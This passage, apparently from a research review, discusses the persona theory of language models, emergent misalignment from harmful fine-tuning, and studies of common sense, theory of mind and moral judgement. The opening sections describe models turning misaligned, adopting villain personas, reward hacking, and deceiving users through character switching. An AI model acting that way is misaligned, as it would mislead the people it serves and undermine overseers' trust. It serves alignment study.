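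Models that were only prompted to be evil didn't show this pattern. Their average correlation was −0.08, and Li and colleagues conclude that harmful training does something different from switching to an evil character. But that average includes correlations of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. The persona selection model can also be true even if training and prompting don't work equally well in every situation. A prompt is present in every conversation, whereas a model trained on insecure code may learn most about how the Assistant behaves in situations that resemble coding.

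Another of their results is harder to explain by a single bad character. They took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its internal state associated with misalignment, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed from the same model a direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code, the share rose to 15.3 per cent. Marks and colleagues can reply that the two kinds of training favour different bad characters, since they already allow for both malicious and sarcastic ones. But their theory becomes harder to test as it allows more characters.

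Vetter and colleagues tested whether human writing can produce the effect. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. This is compatible with the theory, because a story about a villain isn't evidence that the Assistant is one. But they couldn't rule out that the wording of the model-written answers was responsible. The features may still have come from human text originally, even if further training on such text doesn't reliably bring them out.

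Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters consistent and distinct. They measure this by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different roles. On their account, a misaligned model has become worse at playing characters, rather than skilfully playing a villain. That could explain some erratic answers, but it fits less well with Wang and colleagues' finding that one feature can produce a recognisable villain in an undamaged model.

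There is also some doubt about how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code, which looks like a quick return to the old character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries in its own experiments, but attributes them largely to differences in answer length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could move repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Fast recovery is therefore weak evidence for a switch between characters unless the researchers have controlled for details such as answer length.

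### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant's character accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour. On one extreme view, the network only simulates characters, as an operating system runs programs, and any goals belong to those characters. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", in the field's slang) that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

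They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar. Or it could normally simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is still deceived even though neither character lies.

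Marks and colleagues favour the view that a trained assistant's aims come mainly from characters the network learned in pretraining, because reusing these is easier than building something new. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate many kinds of people with different goals, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. The theory is harder to test on behaviour that no person would show, because they attribute such mistakes to the network playing the character badly.

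One of their experiments suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a problem about dice, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

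The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences might influence everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment can distinguish between these explanations. According to Qureshi, Evans guesses that most sophisticated pursuit of goals in current models works through personas, but that reward hacking may come from a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory explains a lot, but complains that Anthropic's list of alternatives reads like free association. The complaint is fair in that none of the alternatives has a test yet that could rule it out.

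## Do current models pass tests of everyday common sense?

A model can talk like a person without knowing what most people know. Researchers have mostly tested for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the best models now do about as well as people on most of the older tests. Yet in early 2026, several widely used models still advised people who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

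### High scores on the older tests

HellaSwag, one of the older tests, gives the start of a story and four possible endings. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. PIQA describes a practical task and offers two ways to do it. For example, the right answer for making Halloween lanterns is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each one. WinoGrande uses sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

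Scores rose quickly after the Winograd contest, in which the best program got 58 per cent. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested DeepMind's Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same text. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the smallest model scored 51 and Gopher scored 71. On HellaSwag, the smallest scored 28 per cent and Gopher scored 79. UNICORN, a model trained on six common-sense datasets, scored above 90 per cent on both. According to *BrainBench* (2026), which introduces a newer test, the best models now come close to human performance on most of the older ones.

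Li and colleagues also gave the models the answer options without the questions. Their software picked the option whose words the model found most probable on average. If the options contained no clues, this method would do no better than guessing. Gopher's results were as follows (Social IQa asks about people's feelings and motives):

| Test | Guessing | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
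| HellaSwag | 25% | 57% | 79% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 51% | 71% |

On PIQA, about three quarters of Gopher's lead over random guessing came from the answer options alone. Larger models were also better at picking the answer without seeing the question, so part of the apparent progress in common sense was progress at spotting which option looked right. The options alone helped much less on WinoGrande and Social IQa, and Gopher got only half the Social IQa questions right.

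When a model scores well after seeing only the answer options, Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of surface cues or flaws in how people wrote the test. This may sometimes be too harsh. If a wrong option said to put a candle in a full milk bottle, a model could reject it without seeing the question, from knowing something about candles and milk. But the score still wouldn't show that the model had understood the task in the question, which is what the test is meant to measure.

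Some of the variation was unrelated to common sense, since changing the format of the prompt or the formula for scoring an option could change the results by up to 19 per cent. Li and colleagues also extrapolated from their six models to estimate that reaching human performance on three of the four tests would take more than 100 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as Gopher had. They assumed that only the size of the models would change. Developers have since changed the training as well, so the estimate was a poor guide to how soon scores would rise.

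Models may also score highly because they have memorised the answers. Many of these tests are on the web, and a model trained on the answers doesn't need to work them out. Gopher's developers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its results. Outsiders can't rule it out for a model whose training text is undisclosed.

The answer keys are also unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues cite an audit by Ying and colleagues (2025), in which independent people contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A model that scores 100 per cent on such a test has learned to agree with whoever wrote the key, even on answers that other people reject. Some items are also ungrammatical, such as this statement from ATOMIC, a collection that Social IQa's writers drew on: "If max accidentally shot then max wants to call the ambulance".

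### Scoring without an answer key

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the public decide what counts as common sense. For each of their 4,407 statements, they asked people two questions:

1. Do you agree with this statement?
2. Do you think most other people would agree with it?

They put the same questions to 35 models, each time in a separate conversation. A respondent's consensus score, C, is the share of statements on which the respondent's own opinion matches that of the human majority. The awareness score, A, is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score is their geometric mean:

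M = √(C × A)

Suppose a model judges ten statements. It agrees with the majority on seven and correctly predicts the majority's opinion on nine. Its overall score is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 79 per cent, which is almost exactly the median for the 2,046 people in the study. Because the score is a geometric mean, respondents must do well on both questions to score highly. Someone who always predicted the majority's opinion correctly but never agreed with it would score zero.

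Some of the results are surprising:

| Respondent | Agrees with the majority | Predicts the majority | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Mixtral-8x22B, an openly available model from the French company Mistral, did best of the 35 models and beat 64.5 per cent of the people. Twenty-five of the models fell below the human median. GPT-5 did worse than Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model with 11 billion parameters, and Llama 2 13B did worse than random guessing. Within families of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 8.6 points. But a model's score was not significantly related to how often users prefer its answers on LMArena, a website where people compare models side by side.

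The statements include 709 aphorisms and 668 claims from American campaign emails, such as the claim that a particular candidate will be an effective leader. On these, the score measures conformity more than knowledge, so GPT-5's lower score does not show that it knows less about daily life than Flan-T5-XXL. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness. Overall, GPT-5 was also better at predicting the majority view than at agreeing with it. Nearly all the models scored higher on statements about facts or the physical world than on the full set.

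The comparison has other limits. The majority opinions came from the same people who were compared with the models. When Nguyen and colleagues also counted each model's own vote, GPT-5's score rose to 77.0 per cent, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues also told GPT-5 not to explain itself, to discourage the reasoning it normally does before it answers. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the results may not apply to its successors.

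### A model as a population

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model can represent a whole population. If a model has a 70 per cent probability of saying "yes" to a statement, they treat it as a society in which 70 per cent of people agree. Pretraining should produce something close to this, since it rewards a model for matching how often people give each answer.

Here each statement gets a score for how far a population treats it as common sense. The score is √(c × a), where c is consensus and a is awareness. Consensus is c = 2 × |d − 0.5|, where d is the share of people who agree with the statement, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's opinion.

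Of 22 people, 19 agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 expected most others to agree. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a score of 0.83. In the society simulated by GPT-3.5, 95 per cent agreed but only 40 per cent expected most others to, which gives a consensus of 0.90, an awareness of 0.40 and a score of 0.60.

Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores. When Nguyen and colleagues split the people into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60 with each other. The true gap is probably larger, because each half had only eleven or twelve people per statement, while the models were compared with the full sample. The full sample's scores are less noisy, so a perfect simulation should have a correlation above 0.60 with them.

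Newer models sometimes did worse. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 but 0.13 for GPT-4o. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent where people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because it rewards a model for settling on one answer. That would fit earlier evidence that reinforcement makes likely answers even more likely. But all 35 models had already been post-trained, so testing this explanation would require comparing them with their base models.

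Some of the differences are hard to explain. People are more likely to treat plain statements as common sense than figures of speech, but Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 did the opposite. The statements were in English and almost all the people lived in the United States, so the study can't show how well models capture common sense elsewhere.

### Questions designed to mislead

If a model has learned which answers usually go with which questions, a good test should make the usual answer wrong, as altered riddles do. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees the boy says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is his mother. An altered version might state at the start that the surgeon is the boy's father and then ask who the surgeon is. A careful reader will get it right, but a model that has seen the original many times may still answer "his mother".

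SimpleBench contains more than 200 questions, each with six options, about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its developer keeps the questions private so that models can't memorise the answers. In September 2024, its website claimed that people could score over 90 per cent while the best models got less than half right. The website now gives the human average as 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4 per cent by November 2025, and Claude Fable had reached 81.9 per cent by June 2026. According to Tabbit, a website that relays the results, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 per cent by September, both above the human average.

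That average comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With only 225 answers, chance alone could move it by about five points in either direction, so a three-point lead doesn't show that the models are better than people. But people no longer have the large lead they had in 2024. SimpleBench's website cited that lead as confirmation that memorised knowledge and approximate reasoning aren't always enough to answer basic questions, and the best models' scores no longer give that argument much support. Although the test questions are private, developers can still train models on similar trick questions, so higher scores may partly reflect a learned tendency to look for tricks.

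### Walk or drive?

In the best-known trick question, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The developer platform Opper put the question to 53 models without any other instructions. Its founder reports in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 42 said to walk. When he repeated the question ten times with each model, only five models got it right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong all ten times.

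People also get this question wrong more often than one might expect. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5 per cent of 10,000 people correctly chose to drive, a better score than 48 of the models and about the same as GPT-5's. People who answer at random are right half the time, so the figure doesn't show how many thought about the question.

The evidence suggests that a model can learn that a car has to be at the car wash, which people rarely bother to write down, and still fail to use that fact. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, it was never right. Details of the user's car and where it was parked raised its success rate to only 30 per cent. Instructions to set out the situation, the task, the action and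 the result before answering raised it to 85 per cent. These instructions contain nothing about cars, so Claude must already have learned the fact it needed. Stating the task before answering apparently made it take the purpose of the trip into account.

The improvement can shrink or disappear when the prompt is longer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 attempts when it had only the reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Many assistants run under long prompts like these, so a model may show less common sense in a product than in a test.

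Both experiments used a single question and small samples, and the question soon became too well known to be a useful test. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, the later model Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive and explained that the dirty car would otherwise still be at home. It may have worked this out, or it may have learned the answer from the many explanations people had posted online by then.

### The same trap with new questions

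For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 new questions that each ask for help with a plan that can't work and include numbers that invite a calculation. The plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model has to point out the problem instead of helping with the plan as if it could work.

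None of the twelve models did well. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and eight of the twelve passed fewer than 30 per cent. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did the calculation without objection in 31.1 per cent of cases, and in another 13.5 per cent it identified the problem but helped anyway. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still complied in 44 per cent of cases.

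These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it had passed so that the problem was harder to spot. Their main results also include no human scores. A hurried person might well work out how many trips the spoon would take, particularly if the question looked like a school exercise.

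Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. They retested four models on the cases in which each had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, the models gave a sound answer in more than 90 per cent of these cases. But a model that noticed the problem the first time already had some of the knowledge. The retest left out the cases in which a model had shown no sign of noticing, where the knowledge is most likely to be missing.

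Their experiment with prompts is more convincing. They told two models to check that a task was feasible before starting it, and both did substantially better on the full set of questions. This instruction worked better than requiring them to state explicitly whether the task could be done. Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes gave this verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

The models therefore seem to have learned much of the relevant common sense from text without learning to use it reliably. This fits poorly with the argument that a model imitating text picks up people's conduct along with their knowledge. One possible explanation is that people's conduct in text depends on context. Questions full of distances and prices often appear in exercises, where the right response is to calculate rather than question the plan. A model that treats the car wash question as an exercise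 would then be imitating people accurately, but in the wrong situation. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why extra numbers make the models do worse and why a reminder about the goal helps so much.

### Mistakes that people don't make

Some errors are harder to attribute to human examples. Models that could do advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and others have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then retracted the answer and apologised.

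Critics see such errors as evidence that models reproduce familiar text without understanding it. The newsletter writer chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, says that a model has to keep to the point of a question even when statistical patterns favour another answer. A model can write a coherent new scene on request and still fail at this, so fluent writing isn't evidence of understanding. *BrainBench* cites a similar argument by Mahowald and colleagues (2024), who hold that competence in language and the ability to reason can exist separately.

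Marks and colleagues accept that these mistakes aren't human-like but think the persona selection model can explain them. They compare a language model to an author whose character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be trying to write a knowledgeable character without knowing the boiling point. In both cases, the author is still writing a character. A mistake would count against their theory only if it had some purpose other than portraying the character, such as if the author had chosen the number to send readers a coded message.

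On this account, the model is imitating a knowledgeable assistant but fails because of its own limits. The "strawberry" error fits this account well, since a model receives text as tokens and doesn't see the individual letters as a reader does. The error about 9.11 may owe more to human writing, since section 9.11 of a manual comes after section 9.9. Marks and colleagues suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself because it modeled the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

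This reply is plausible, but it could explain nearly any mistake as a good aim poorly executed. The car wash question is a harder case for it than "strawberry", because Jo's experiment shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed despite having the knowledge it needed. Marks and colleagues would have to say that the model's limits include failing to use what it knows. The critics' account has a similar weakness. If "no understanding" means that the knowledge is missing, the results with better prompts count against it. If it means only that a model sometimes fails to apply what it knows, it also describes the 28.5 per cent of people who chose to walk.

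Better tests could narrow the disagreement. The car wash question could come in pairs with opposite answers, like the Winograd schemas. One user wants to wash a car, while another has left an umbrella at the car wash and wants it back. A model that has learned to say "drive" will get the second question wrong, and one that decides by distance will get the first wrong. With enough new pairs about bicycles, prams and broken televisions, a model could do well only by working out what each person wants to do. Consistent failure on such pairs, even after a reminder to consider the goal, would support the critics.

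Testing the persona selection model would also require looking inside the network. Researchers can already find features that track a model's character, and they could check whether the right answer is in the model's internal state when it writes a wrong one. If the answer is absent, the model probably didn't know it, as Marks and colleagues suggest for "strawberry". Otherwise, researchers would need to explain why an assistant supposed to be helpful and knowledgeable didn't give it.

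## Do models judge people and situations as humans do?

A right answer is weak evidence of where a model learned it. A calculator and a schoolchild will both give 56 for 7 × 8, but only the child is likely to give 54. A program that gave 54 about as often as children do probably learned from them. Similarly, if a language model learned by imitating people's writing, it should share their errors and biases, and its answers should vary where people disagree.

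Errors that models share with people don't prove imitation. A model may have a human bias because the shortcut behind it usually works, or because RLHF rewarded answers that appealed to biased judges. Comparing an assistant with its base model helps to separate these explanations, since any similarity that comes from pretraining should already be present in the base model.

### Shared mistakes in logic

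Suppose all birds lay eggs. Hens and crocodiles both lay eggs, but it doesn't follow that either is a bird. People are still more likely to accept the argument about hens, because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a content effect.

Content can also help people reason. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but most people miss the 7. They do much better if the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone with a beer must be an adult. They then check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

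Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models both kinds of problem, and a third in which they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Like the people, the models were more accurate when the content supported the correct inference. McCarthy's advice taker was meant to reason in formal logic, so it would have treated hens and crocodiles alike. The result fits imitation well, although any system that uses background knowledge to save effort might show a similar pattern.

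Some of these human errors have since become rarer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), cited in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), found human-like intuitive errors in earlier language models but not in ChatGPT. Other biases can grow stronger when developers train a model to follow instructions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of pretraining, later training and chance on such biases. It concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them.

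### What does Sam think is in the bag?

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. The usual test is a story about someone with a false belief. Suppose Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. To answer correctly that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, a reader has to set aside the knowledge that it contains popcorn.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new tasks of this type, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), and tested eleven models on them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

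Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, objected to an earlier version of Kosinski's study. He made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent, so that Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. The model then gave wrong answers, as it would if it had learned only how such stories usually end.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories in small steps to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. On this account, the errors reflect gaps in knowledge about containers as much as gaps in knowledge about minds.

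People find the altered stories harder than Ullman assumed. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave such variations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models were following a familiar script or forgetting about transparency. Because people fail too, a model's failure on an altered story isn't clear evidence that it differs from people.

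In their main study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with a total of 1,907 people on five kinds of test. The people and the models nearly all got the false-belief stories right, including new ones that the models couldn't have memorised. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about misdirection.

GPT-4 did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill might be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it replied that the story didn't make this clear. The expected answer is that she didn't know. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could make the human inference even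 though it hadn't given it as an answer before. They suspect that measures to stop the model from speculating made it too cautious. That would make this a result of post-training, but they had no base model to compare it with.

LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the same test, but further tests suggested that this was because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant. The speaker in a faux pas story never knows the fact that makes the remark offensive, so this assumption led to an almost perfect score. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, as researchers do when studying animals.

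### From a belief to an action

People mostly use theory of mind to predict what others will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested this use with SimpleToM, a set of stories with separate questions about what a character knows and how the character will behave. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about mental states but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour. This is like knowing that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet, yet expecting her to complain about the mould before she buys the packet.

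A model reads the whole story, including the parts the characters don't know. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) warns that this "omniscient knowledge" makes it hard to tell whether an answer reflects a character's belief or the model's own information. Asking for an action that depends only on what the character knows is therefore a better test than asking what the character believes.

Much of the gap in SimpleToM could be closed. Further training helped, but the researchers also improved the model's answers a lot without changing its weights. As with the car wash question, the model had more relevant knowledge than its ordinary answers showed.

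*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports a less favourable result from two settings with the same logical structure, one about containers and one about movies. In each, GPT-4o was told what a character wanted and did, and had to estimate what the character believed. Overall, its estimates in one setting did not predict its estimates in the other, as they should have if it had a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but the test shows why a high score on one kind of story may not carry over to another.

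### Moral judgement

Models reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies about right and wrong. People are more willing to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several than to push one person onto the tracks to save several. *A moral Turing test* collected answers to such dilemmas from thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, and found the same framing effect in the models.

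On familiar questions, models' moral ratings also tend to match people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed this for thirty scenarios and then changed a few words in each. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral, and their ratings correlated less with people's across the reworded scenarios. The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. That may be too sweeping, since newer models score better on reworded riddles, but the prisoner example is a clear failure of moral common sense.

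Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements are unsound because the studies confused moral preferences with preferences for certain labels or positions.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases that affect the advice a user gets. In their first study, they compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. The models also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

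Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. For example, a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague, but also say no when asked whether to keep quiet, which is the opposite advice. The models still showed both biases on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, while people showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

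Imitation might explain a weak omission bias, since many people have one, but it doesn't explain why the models' bias was stronger than people's. In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes the biases. In this case, it seems to have made models less like people.

The largest recent comparison concerns the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had found that models broadly share people's preferences, such as saving more lives and putting humans before pets, but hold them more rigidly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance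 D from human preferences fell with model size S roughly as:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

According to this formula, a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to people, and a model must be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

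Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire about the values behind moral judgements and found the opposite trend. Models' answers differed from those of a representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. The two studies are compatible, because someone can agree with the majority about whom a car should spare while caring much less than most people about, for example, loyalty. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between models' verdicts and the motives they attribute to people.

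Models also disagree with each other less than people do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) on the limited variance of models' answers. It also cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's concrete judgements don't follow the principles it endorses, though people can be inconsistent in this way too.

### Predicting how people will respond

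If models have learned how people react, they should be able to predict the results of experiments on people. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and then all participants answer the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the message.

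The researchers described imaginary participants to GPT-4, including their age, education and politics, and had it answer as each of them would. The effects calculated from these answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that correlations remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. Memorised results therefore can't explain most of its success.

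GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. Bickley, an economist who wrote about the study, notes that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong. taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* reports that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, so this may be another error the model shares with people.

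Predictions were less accurate for a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of experts. *A Large-Scale Replication of Psychological Experiments with LLMs* (2024) found that GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of main effects, such as one message being more persuasive than another. The model reproduced only 47 per cent of interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades the young but annoys the old.

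This ability appeared quite suddenly. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the results of a large study of emotions and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts.

Predicting the average response of a group is easier than predicting what one person will say. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study finding that "digital twins", which are models that stand in for particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views. These results also come mostly from post-trained models, so they show that such models can play human participants on request, but not where the models learned to do it.

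### Base models compared with assistants

Binz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of base and post-trained models so far. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants had to press one key for a real word and another for a made-up one. A model of human behaviour has to allow for mistakes like those of one participant, who correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane".

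The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a person's response and recorded the probability the model assigned to that response. This is the same kind of loss that developers use in pretraining, applied to people's choices. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These differences were small but appeared in three families of models and in every type of experiment.

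The gap between base and instruction-trained models has grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over these generations. The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

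After post-training, the models' top choice matched the human response less often, so overconfidence can't fully explain the change. If post-training had only made the models too sure of the most common answer, as it seems to do with statements of common sense, their top choice would have matched as often as before.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much more lopsided result in games where people deal with the same opponent repeatedly. In the persuasion game, for example, a seller knows whether a product is good and a buyer has to decide whether to believe the sales talk. Over twenty rounds, buyers can learn to trust the seller or to stop listening. The researchers compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions. After excluding pairs that gave unreliable or very poor predictions,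 they counted which model's predictions had the higher correlation with what people did:

| Game | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |

The base models still won about five times as often when both models received prompts in the same format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do also made no difference, so it is less likely that the assistants lost because they gave their own choices instead of forecasts. However, a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were, and the people in these games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it.

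The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won the comparison about four times as often on one-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They were also better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people act from how theory or other people would have them act. In a single round, people often behave roughly as theory recommends. After a few rounds they start to reward kindness and hold grudges, and a model trained to give answers that people approve of underestimates how much they do so.

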